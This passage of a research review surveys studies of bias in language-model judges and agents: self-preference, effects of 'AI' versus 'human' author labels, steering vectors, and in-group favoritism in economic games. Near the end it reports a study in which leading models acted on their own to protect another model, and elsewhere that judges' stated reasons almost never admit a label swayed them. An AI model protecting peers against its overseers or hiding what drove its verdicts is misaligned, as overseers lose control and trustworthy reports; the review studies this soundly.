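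In a second experiment, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers had the judge's style. Recognition and preference both rose, although removing the style difference should have lowered them. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the style is the same, the judge identifies and favors the answer it agrees with. The result is also hard to explain by predictability, since the paraphrase presumably made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge.

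To test style against belief, they then paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with one written by the rival. The three stronger judges were more likely to pick the correct choice when they had written the explanation for it. This suggests that they respond to their own writing even when it argues against their earlier answer, but a stronger model's explanation may simply be better.

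Removing style altogether seems to remove much of the preference. This may be why *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no significant self-preference. Its judges rated selections that models had made, which revealed nothing about prose style. The study attributes the result to the judges having too little to recognize, but any explanation based on style predicts the same result.

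In the medical ranking experiment of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges who wrote each answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%. If self-preference depended on recognition, the labels should have strengthened it, at least in judges that didn't already know which answers were theirs. The judges may already have recognized their own answers, or the labels may have made them more careful. Either way, a lack of information about authorship wasn't limiting the bias.

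### Changing a judge from the inside

Researchers can also intervene in the model instead of the text. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward some behavior. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery found such a vector in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. According to St. Amand and colleagues, the vector changes whether the model treats a text as its own. They add that when the same model was shown two texts, it could tell its own from a comparable model's, but it did worse when the texts had similar lengths, so part of its skill came from length.

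*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) steered preference instead. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families decided by majority which summary was better. One kind of steering vector was the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices. The other was found by searching for values that reversed biased choices. The table shows how often each method changed the judge's original choice. A perfect method would score 100% in the first results column and 0% in the other two.

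| Method | Authors | Wrongly chose own | Rightly chose own | Rightly chose rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | Hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector | Shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Searched vector | Hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Searched vector | Shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Retraining | n/a | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vectors reversed nearly all the unjustified choices, but also most of the justified choices of the judge's own summary. They seem to have pushed the judge toward the rival's summary regardless of merit. The searched vector with hidden authors changed about half of the correct choices. Retraining changed far fewer of them, but corrected only half of the errors. A written reminder about self-preference changed none of the unjustified choices but all of the justified choices of the judge's own summary. This result is hard to explain and is a reason to treat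 the last two columns with caution.

The averaged vector works when authors are hidden, which suggests that the judge's activations distinguish its own summaries from GPT-3.5's in some way. But because GPT-3.5 was the only other model, the vector may represent a difference in style between Llama and GPT-3.5. If it moved the judge's choices in the same way when two other models had written the summaries, it would not be specific to the judge's own text. A more direct test of the causal claim would be to change the judge's belief about authorship with a vector and measure whether its preference changes accordingly.

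### Text the judge did not write

Recognition could add to a judge's preference for its own text, particularly in work such as code, where judges that label a program as their own also excuse more of its failures. Recognition can explain little of the preference in Laurito and colleagues' shopping data, because the judges there liked other models' product descriptions almost as much as their own.

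Mistaking another model's text for its own probably doesn't explain why a judge favors that text. In Davidson and colleagues' study, weaker models did claim stronger models' answers as their own, but they seem to have based those claims on their opinion of the answers, so the claims can't explain that opinion. Some models also make such mistakes too rarely to explain their preference. In Bai and colleagues' naming test, at least half of the ten models never named themselves as the author of any text.

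The judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favored answers from related models about as much as their own. Recognizing their own writing can't explain their preference for related models' answers, but similar style or shared beliefs about medicine could.

A judge might instead recognize machine writing in general and favor it for that reason. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, so models probably have some of this ability. St. Amand and colleagues say they did not vary the meaning of "self" (the same model, its family or any AI). Favoring text because a machine wrote it would also be a form of group loyalty, and testing for it requires changing the judge's belief about who wrote the text without changing the text.

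## What changes when a text is labeled as written by AI

Researchers can change a text's author label, which may be true or false, without changing the text. This lets them measure the effect of the stated author separately from the effect of the wording. In most experiments, model judges rate a text lower when it is labeled as written by AI than when it is labeled as written by a human. We would expect the opposite if models were loyal to machines as a group.

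### One story in thirty styles

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) draws on *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one anecdote in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the anecdote in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two passages better matched the named style. Some comparisons had no labels, some had true labels, and some had swapped labels that credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau and vice versa. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged all the models' versions against Queneau's.

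The table shows how often the judges chose the machine's passage.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 |
| 14 models, second experiment | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | +25.8 |

People and models both favored the passage labeled as human, and the models' preference was 2.5 times as large. Each of the 13 models showed a stronger preference than the human average. But every labeled comparison paired a human label with an AI label, so the last column combines any penalty for "AI" with any bonus for "human".

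The original labels named Queneau, who invented the exercises, and a judge could reasonably take his name as a sign of a good match. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with labels that praised the AI ("written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human"). The bias was about as large each time. They didn't repeat the test with people, so people and models can be compared only on the original labels.

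One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this attempt in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were true and in 23 of 36 when the label credited Queneau. People chose it less often when it was credited to Queneau, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under true labels. Language models are poor at tracking single letters, so they may rely more on the label when they can't check whether a text follows the rule.

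The models also gave a short reason after each choice. In 5,846 cases from the second experiment, the same model discussed the same two passages under opposite labels, and it changed its choice in 32.5% of them. The reasons changed too. Models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the translator's Cockney exercise when the passage was labeled as human-written, and one called it nearly incomprehensible when the passage was labeled as AI-written. When a model made an argument about rule-following under both labels, it used the argument to support the other passage in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

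An AI judge's stated reasons are unlikely to reveal that a label influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented author labels to pairs of answers and stories, then swapped the labels. Six older AI judges favored expert authors, followed by human, language model and unknown authors, so "AI" wasn't the worst label a text could have. Their reasons mentioned the label in at most 2% of cases.

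### Liking the text and marking down the label

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, varied the true author and the label separately. They took 150 health questions that professionals had answered, had GPT-4o write answers of similar length, and labeled the answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated". All eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'. All eight also trusted an answer more when it was labeled as human, although the difference wasn't significant for every judge.

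Forty people without medical training showed the same pattern. Their average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

GPT-4o's answers scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher under either label, and the AI label lowered scores by a little over 0.1 points, whoever had written the answer. The two effects are roughly additive. A judge that works this way will prefer machine text when it sees no labels and rate the same text lower when it is labeled as AI-written. With accurate labels, GPT-4o's answers would still have scored higher, 3.78 to 3.67.

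Whether honest labels would remove favoritism in a market therefore depends on which effect is larger. In the Queneau experiment, true labels cut the odds that a model chose the machine passage by slightly more than half. In Laurito and colleagues' shopping test, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. The same cut would lower that to about 78%, still far above people's 36%. This estimate is rough because the size of the label effect varies with the task.

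Like the Villanova readers of short stories, people rate machine-written advice and poems higher than human ones, but they also favor writing they are told is human. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated machine-written advice above human advice, 4.05 to 3.46, whatever the label, and advice labeled human above advice labeled AI, 3.91 to 3.60. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and human poems 4.18. Telling readers that named poets, and not an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. The readers who were told nothing also took AI poems for human work more often than human poems (61% against 55%), so mistaking unlabeled machine text for a person's may raise its ratings.

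### Where labels matter less

A label has less effect on models when the question has little to do with the author. In *Label Over Logic?* by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. People gave the faulty comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as human and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels.

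GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the judges in the health study, where the human label raised trust. The results probably differ because the judges were asked different questions. Authorship is relevant to how far one should trust a health answer, but not to whether an argument is valid. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, is consistent with this explanation. Swapping the human and AI labels moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 4 points on factual answers and by 16 points on creative writing.

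The effects are also small for some of the newest judges. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the file name, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each judge scored 90 texts written by models from the same three companies 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI name than under a human name. On four texts Popov wrote himself, the AI names lowered scores from the GPT and Gemini judges but raised those from Claude.

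Such small averages can hide larger effects on single documents. Compared with a neutral file name, one naming a rival company's AI raised Claude's score for Popov's article on Welsh chess by 0.77 points and lowered the score for his teaching assignment by 0.11.

Popov also measured how much models favor their own company's texts when the texts are unlabeled, using a calculation much like Żatuchin's. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected from the texts' quality and GPT's general severity as a grader. Gemini 4 Argon scored its company's texts 0.55 points higher than expected, even though it deducted points when a text carried an AI name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its company's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

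### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

While the labels discussed so far distinguish machines from people, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests labels that distinguish a judge's own work from another model's. Ten models each assembled sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and the same models scored the sets from 1 to 7. To test the labels, the researchers paired a judge's own set with another model's set that the judge had scored almost the same. The judge then saw each set described once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

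The table's middle column shows how many points the "own" label added relative to the "other" label. The last column shows how much judges preferred their own sets when unlabeled, after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge.

| Score | Effect of the "own" label | Self-preference without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | +0.53 | −0.13 |
| Dimensionality (how far the parts depend on each other) | +0.57 | +0.04 |
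| Coherence | +0.29 | +0.04 |
| Tellability (whether the story is worth telling) | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| Average | +0.43 | 0.00 |

The last column leaves out two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. With them included, the average was +0.18. The study's finding of no significant self-preference, mentioned earlier, comes from an analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary by judge. In the labeled test, who actually wrote the text made almost no difference (+0.02), so a false "own" label had about the same effect as a true one.

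All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, eight judges raised sets labeled as their own, and eight lowered sets labeled as another model's. No judge scored sets significantly higher when told that another language model had made them, which is evidence against a general loyalty to machines. Only the "other" label mentions a language model, which may explain part of the drop but can't explain the rise under "your own selection".

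The effect was weaker and less uniform in a second test on research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Simple self-favoritism would have raised all three scores. These labels could matter when a system tells a model that it wrote the draft it is reviewing.

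A label that names a particular model also brings in that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing under true and false names. Claude's texts received 60% of preferences when labeled correctly but about 18% when labeled "Gemini". Gemini gave ChatGPT's texts 60.7% when they were labeled "Claude". A model that prefers texts under its own name may therefore just be favoring a name that the other models also associate with good work.

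### AI as a subject

Models do favor AI in another sense, as something to recommend. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for the five best options in each of four categories: investments, fields of study, careers and startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. The prompts asked for the "top" or "most promising" current options, which may have encouraged models to name AI. No one knows how often AI ought to appear.

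In other experiments, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' estimates with actual figures. They used US government records to match AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, state and industry. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only a job's title to that of its matched AI job raised the salary estimate by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programs award, by 28% more than for similar computing programs.

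A model's view of AI as a subject is separate from how it judges AI authorship. It can recommend a career in AI and still mark down a poem because the poem is labeled as AI-written.

### Possible causes of the penalty

Models may have learned to penalize AI-labeled text from human prejudice in their training data. Haverals and Martin suggest that this data often pairs mentions of AI authorship with criticism, so an AI label makes critical language more likely. This could also explain why the same models are optimistic about AI careers, since people write enthusiastically about AI as an industry and scornfully about AI as an author. If the models were loyal to machines, we would expect them to favor AI in both cases.

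But copying readers' prejudice doesn't explain why models showed a larger bias than the people in the same experiment. People don't always show that prejudice, either. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people stories of about 200 words and found that labels didn't systematically change their average ratings, though readers assumed that a story labeled human had taken much longer to write. Models learn from what people publish about AI writing, which may be harsher than the ratings people give it.

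Training on people's ratings is another possible explanation. It rewards a model for agreeing with people, and Haverals and Martin think the model may come to treat anything human as more reliable. Sun and colleagues are similarly concerned that models trained to match human preferences may pick up people's reliance on labels. Haverals and Martin's argument has a gap, because deferring to a person's judgment of an answer is different from preferring a person's writing. If the raters saw no author labels, a model could not learn about labels directly from their ratings, and in several of the blind tests people preferred the machine's text. Deference to people also can't explain why judges prefer their own work to that of "another language model", since neither label mentions a person.

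Finally, a judge's answers may reflect cues about what the tester wants. A prompt that asks about style and also states who wrote each passage implies that authorship matters, and a model trained to please its users may give the answer they seem to expect. If so, less conspicuous labels should have less effect. Popov's file names did have small effects, but he also used newer judges and asked for scores instead of choices.

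A simple test would be to tell the judge that the labels were assigned at random. A judge that was guessing at the tester's wishes, or using the label as evidence of quality, should then ignore the label. If the label had instead made critical language more likely, some of the penalty should remain. Testing the same model before and after it was trained on people's ratings would show whether the penalty existed before that training.

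## Group loyalty toward counterparts labeled as AI

An AI label usually lowers a model's rating of a text, but models may respond differently when the label describes a counterpart. In a game, the labeled player can gain or lose from the model's choice. A model with group loyalty toward machines would give more to a counterpart labeled as AI than to one labeled as human, even if it expected both to play the same way. The idea comes from experiments with people, who favor their own group even when the basis for the grouping is trivial.

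### Favoritism between arbitrary groups of people

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to find the minimal conditions under which people discriminate between groups. They assigned schoolboys to two groups at random but told them the split was based on something trivial, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided rewards between two others, knowing little about them except their groups, and could never give anything to himself.

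The options came in a matrix with one column for each option and one row for each recipient. For example, the columns might run in even steps from 7 points for a member of the boy's own group and 1 for an outsider, through 13 each, to 19 for the member and 25 for the outsider. A boy who wants the most for his group picks the last column, while a boy who mainly wants his group to come out ahead picks a column near the first, even though the member of his group can get up to 12 fewer points. Tajfel's participants favored their own group, sometimes even when its members got a smaller reward as a result.

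Psychologists disagree about why people favor their own group, and *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* describes the two main accounts. In the social identity account, people who identify with a group develop a preference for its members' gains over outsiders' gains. The other account, bounded generalized reciprocity, attributes favoritism to a belief that favors circulate within the group. People therefore help other members in order to keep a good reputation and receive help in turn.

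Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues tested the two accounts by running two versions of Tajfel's experiment. In one, allocators also received whatever the others gave them, as in the original. In the other, they knew they would get a fixed payment. According to *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, people favored their group only in the first version. If they had cared more about their own group, they would have favored it in both. In a later prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with their own group only when they believed the other player knew about the shared membership.

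The wider evidence fits both accounts. A meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, summarized in *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, found that people cooperate more with their own group and expect more cooperation from it. Both effects were small to medium. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found favoritism in every country studied, though its size varied widely. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. Generous participants discriminated more than selfish ones.

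### Agents facing another group of agents, or of humans

Wang and colleagues, in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, recreated Tajfel's experiment with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent had the profile of a student at the same school and divided points between two other students by picking one of 13 columns. In one setting, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human.

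Column 7 treats the two recipients equally or nearly so, and lower-numbered columns favor the member of the agent's own group. The three types of matrix differ in how much the outsider loses when the agent favors its fellow member. In the first, the outsider loses roughly twice what the fellow member gains, in the second about the same amount, and in the third roughly half. The table shows the average column that agents chose when one recipient came from each group.

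| Outsider's loss compared with the member's gain | Other group made up of agents | Other group made up of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages stayed between 6.5 and 7.1 in both settings. The agents therefore favored their own group over another group of agents, and did so more strongly when it took fewer points from the outsider. In the equal-loss matrix, column 4 gives the fellow member 15 points and the outsider 9, instead of 12 each. The preference disappeared when the outsider was presented as human.

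Wang and colleagues conclude that models learned from human writing to favor their own group, and separately learned a norm about how to treat humans, which limits this bias. The norm seems to depend on whether the agent believes the humans are real. When agents had reason to doubt this, they favored their own group again, in some cases as strongly as they had against other agents.

In the first setting, agents favored "Group A" over "Group B", but the agents in both groups were the same kind of system, so this wasn't loyalty to machines. Only the second setting had agents choose between an AI and a human. They treated the two equally, since favoring the humans would have moved the averages above 7. If a norm of care toward humans produced the change, it was a norm of treating humans and AIs equally.

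The human label may have reduced favoritism for reasons other than care for humans. Each agent played a schoolchild, so "human" described its own role as well as the other group, which may have blurred the boundary between them. The label may also have made the groups seem less like rivals at one school. A condition with the other group labeled as AI agents would help separate these explanations, because favoritism should persist under that label if care for humans explains the result.

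The experiment can't show whether agents favored their group because they preferred it or because they expected favors from its members. To rule out strategic motives, Wang and colleagues kept allocations anonymous and gave agents nothing from their own decisions. But they also told each agent that its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. This resembles the version of Yamagishi's experiment in which people did favor their group.

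### Trusting a human or an agent

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly compared human and AI labels in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, using the trust game with a $10 stake. The senders were GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. The researchers described the other player as a human or a language-model agent and compared the amounts sent with those sent to a player they hadn't described.

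Most models sent more money to humans than to agents. Vicuna-33B, for example, sent $0.40 more to a player described as human than to one with no description, and $0.84 less to a player described as an agent. Models loyal to other machines would have sent more to agents. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The senders in this experiment also played people, using 53 personas that GPT-4 had written to imitate the variety of human participants. Each persona had a name, age, gender, address, job and background. A model playing a 40-year-old teacher has more reason to identify with humans than with AI agents. The preference for humans could therefore still be group loyalty, with the model's group depending on its persona. It could also be a sensible judgment about need, since a person can spend money and an AI agent usually can't.

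The amount a player sends in a trust game reflects both kindness and the hope of getting something back. Xie and colleagues separated the two with the dictator game, which is the same except that the receiver can't return anything. People sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3, so its decisions seem to depend much less than people's on the prospect of a return. But the researchers tested the human and agent labels only in the trust game, so it is unclear whether the labels change a model's kindness or its expectations.

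People respond to such labels too. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against opponents presented as a human, a rule-based AI or a language-model agent. The stated identity significantly affected most measures of cooperation. Models could therefore have learned from human writing to respond differently to these labels, without any view of their own about machines.

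### Told that the other player is the same model

An agent might favor its own model but no other AI. Long and Teplica tested this in their 20-round public goods game, in which an agent gets back only 0.8 of each point it puts into the shared pool. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. Depending on the condition, they told each agent either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing its own model. They also instructed some agents to put collective welfare first and others to put their own payoff first, and ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

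The table shows how much the average contribution changed when agents believed they were playing their own model. Both players had the same instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without reminding agents each round who their opponent was or asking them to explain their moves.

| Model | Cooperative, original | Cooperative, reworded | Neutral, original | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, original | Selfish, reworded |
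|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the original experiment, agents with cooperative instructions contributed less when playing a supposed copy of themselves, and agents with selfish instructions contributed more. Loyalty to their own model should instead have raised contributions under every instruction. Long and Teplica suspect that the models' knowledge of their own abilities explains the split, because some wrote in their reasoning that both players could reason equally well. Cooperative agents may also have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

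The order of information in the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The generic prompt began with the instruction to be cooperative or selfish, whereas the other prompt named the opponent first. If the instruction had less effect in second place, cooperative agents would become less generous and selfish agents more generous, as happened. With neutral prompts, which had no such instruction, the changes were small. The order can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reworded prompts kept it but produced much smaller effects. The wording differed too, since one reworded prompt described a game "against" another AI and the other a game "with" a named model.

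In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Each point an agent gave to the shared pool returned only 0.4 points to that agent. When the agents were truthfully told that the others were copies, Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more per round, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Copies may also make the same moves because they reason alike rather than out of loyalty.

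The study compares only "another AI" with "yourself", so it can't show whether agents are more loyal to AIs than to humans. Long and Teplica suggest adding a human opponent in future work.

### When giving has a cost

In the experiments by Tajfel and by Wang and colleagues, allocators gave up nothing by favoring their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still favor their group when they could keep the points for themselves, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent then made a series of one-time decisions. In one version it had to give all ten points away, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

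Chen measures favoritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other, and separates two influences on it:

label effect = favoritism with group labels − favoritism without labels (neither with any history)

history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels alone

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
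|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own group based on an arbitrary label. Across the 12 models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. GPT-4o mini, which Wang and colleagues used for their agents, showed a modest label effect even when giving was free. The newest large models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either version.

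Part of the drop in favoritism is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps eight of its ten points can favor its group by at most two, however strong its preference. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while nearly all those with a history kept fewer than three, so the agents with a history had more points left to show favoritism with. Comparing shares of the points given away would separate generosity from favoritism better than comparing points does. The drop is still informative, because an agent willing to sacrifice for its group could have kept less.

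To find out why history matters, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. In the first script, each group favored its own members. In the second, everyone divided points evenly. In the third, the agent's group favored the other group. In the fourth, each group favored itself, but the particular member of the agent's group had always been stingy to the agent, while the particular outsider had been generous. The table shows the resulting favoritism when giving left the agent with less. Negative numbers mean the agent favored the outsider.

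| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone divides evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

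Chen concludes that the agents copy what they have seen their group do, whether its members favor each other or outsiders. The third script also helps answer the objection that models just reproduce Tajfel's result from their training data, since a model doing that would favor its own group. In the fourth script, stronger models judge individuals by their record, while the smallest ones follow the group.

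GPT-6 Astra behaved fairly in the real rounds because it divided points evenly from the start, so its history contained no favoritism. When it was shown a history of favoritism, it showed favoritism too. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders but mostly did not copy favoritism toward its own group, so it may resist such favoritism to some degree.

Agents also favored strangers who had the group's label but had not taken part in the earlier interactions. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar players new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had been recognizing individuals by name, so without a familiar name or a label they had no basis for favoritism. When agents changed groups, most favored strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one, which is hard to reconcile with deep attachment.

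These results are more reliable for strong models than for weak ones. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim for only nine models. All the players were AI agents, so the experiment shows how models respond to group labels in general. Unlike "Blue," "AI" is a label that models already associate with a great deal of writing.

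### Competition between teams of agents

Rivalry could strengthen loyalty, as it may do among people. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with three types of prisoner's dilemma tournament among six copies of a small open model. In the first, each agent played for itself against every other agent. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only the rival team. In the third, the agents were also in teams but played both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

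| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third type, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it played only rivals. Tonini and Galke suspect that it understood the game less well, since it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponent.

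Group loyalty isn't needed to explain this. Agents in teams were told to aim for the highest team score. If two teammates both cooperate, the team earns 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Cooperating with a teammate is therefore the best way to follow the instruction, whatever the agent thinks of its team. Six of the 15 matches in the third type of tournament were also between teammates, compared with none in the second, and that difference alone would raise average cooperation.

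Hostility from another group had no consistent effect in Chen's experiments. After five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group, GPT-4o favored its own group by 2.4 points more, while GPT-5.1 favored it by 2.0 points less. Betrayal by members of the agent's own group had a clearer effect. Agents on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave much less even to members who had taken no active part, and most of these agents kept the points instead of giving them to the other group. The damage was repaired better when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders than when the offenders apologized or the stolen points were returned. This fits Chen's account, since a reprimand shows the agent what its group approves of.

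### Whether an AI label creates loyalty

The table lists the comparisons by the labels involved.

| Study | Game | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Trust game | Human or AI agent | Most models sent more to the human |
| Wang and colleagues | Dividing points between others | Own group of agents or a group of humans | No difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Dividing points between others | Own or other group, all agents | Favored own group |
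| Long and Teplica, two players | Public goods | Own model or another AI | Less under cooperative and more under selfish instructions, weaker after rewording |
| Long and Teplica, four copies | Public goods | Own model or another AI | Usually more, where the change was significant |
| Chen | Dividing points, with a cost | Own or other group, all agents | Favored own group, except the newest large models |
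| Tonini and Galke | Prisoner's dilemma | Teammate or rival, all agents | More cooperation with teammates |

Only the first two rows compare an AI with a human, and models didn't favor the AI in either. On this evidence, the label "AI" doesn't create loyalty by itself. The favoritism in the other rows comes from team names, shared history or instructions, any of which could also divide one group of AIs from another.

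The evidence is weak because in both human comparisons the agents were playing the role of people. An agent that knows it is an AI, and has no persona, might define its group differently. A better test would give such an agent ten points to keep or to divide between two strangers, one labeled as human and one as AI. Switching the labels and adding a version with no labels would show whether the agent was favoring one side or penalizing the other. Outside such games, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that leading models acted to protect another model without being told to, and did so more strongly when that model had been cooperative.

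Some models probably have a norm of care toward humans. This would explain why most of Xie and colleagues' models sent more to humans, and it fits the higher ratings that judges give to text labeled as human. It is much less certain that the norm holds back a loyalty to machines. The best evidence is that Wang and colleagues' agents showed favoritism again when they doubted that the humans were real, but this comes from one small model and a task in which the agents gave up nothing by playing favorites. If the pattern holds more widely, the norm would protect people least where an agent can't tell whether it is dealing with a human, which is the case in most text exchanges.

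The newest models may be more likely to pick up favoritism from other agents' behavior than from the AI label itself. A model that divides points evenly with strangers can still start favoring its own group after seeing other members do so. If AI agents in a market routinely gave each other better terms than they gave people, a new agent might learn to do the same. Chen's agents had no human counterparts, so it is unknown whether a norm of care toward humans would prevent this.

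## Beliefs about how rationally the counterpart will play

An agent with no preference between people and machines may still play differently against each because it expects different moves from them. For example, a chess player who sets a simple trap for a beginner won't try it on a computer, because they expect the computer to see it. If models expect AIs to play more rationally than people, this could explain some behavior that looks like favoritism and some that looks like hostility.

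### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists measure such expectations with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. They call it a beauty contest after a passage by John Maynard Keynes, quoted in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014). Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose picks best matched the average preference, so a reader's own taste helped only if other readers shared it.

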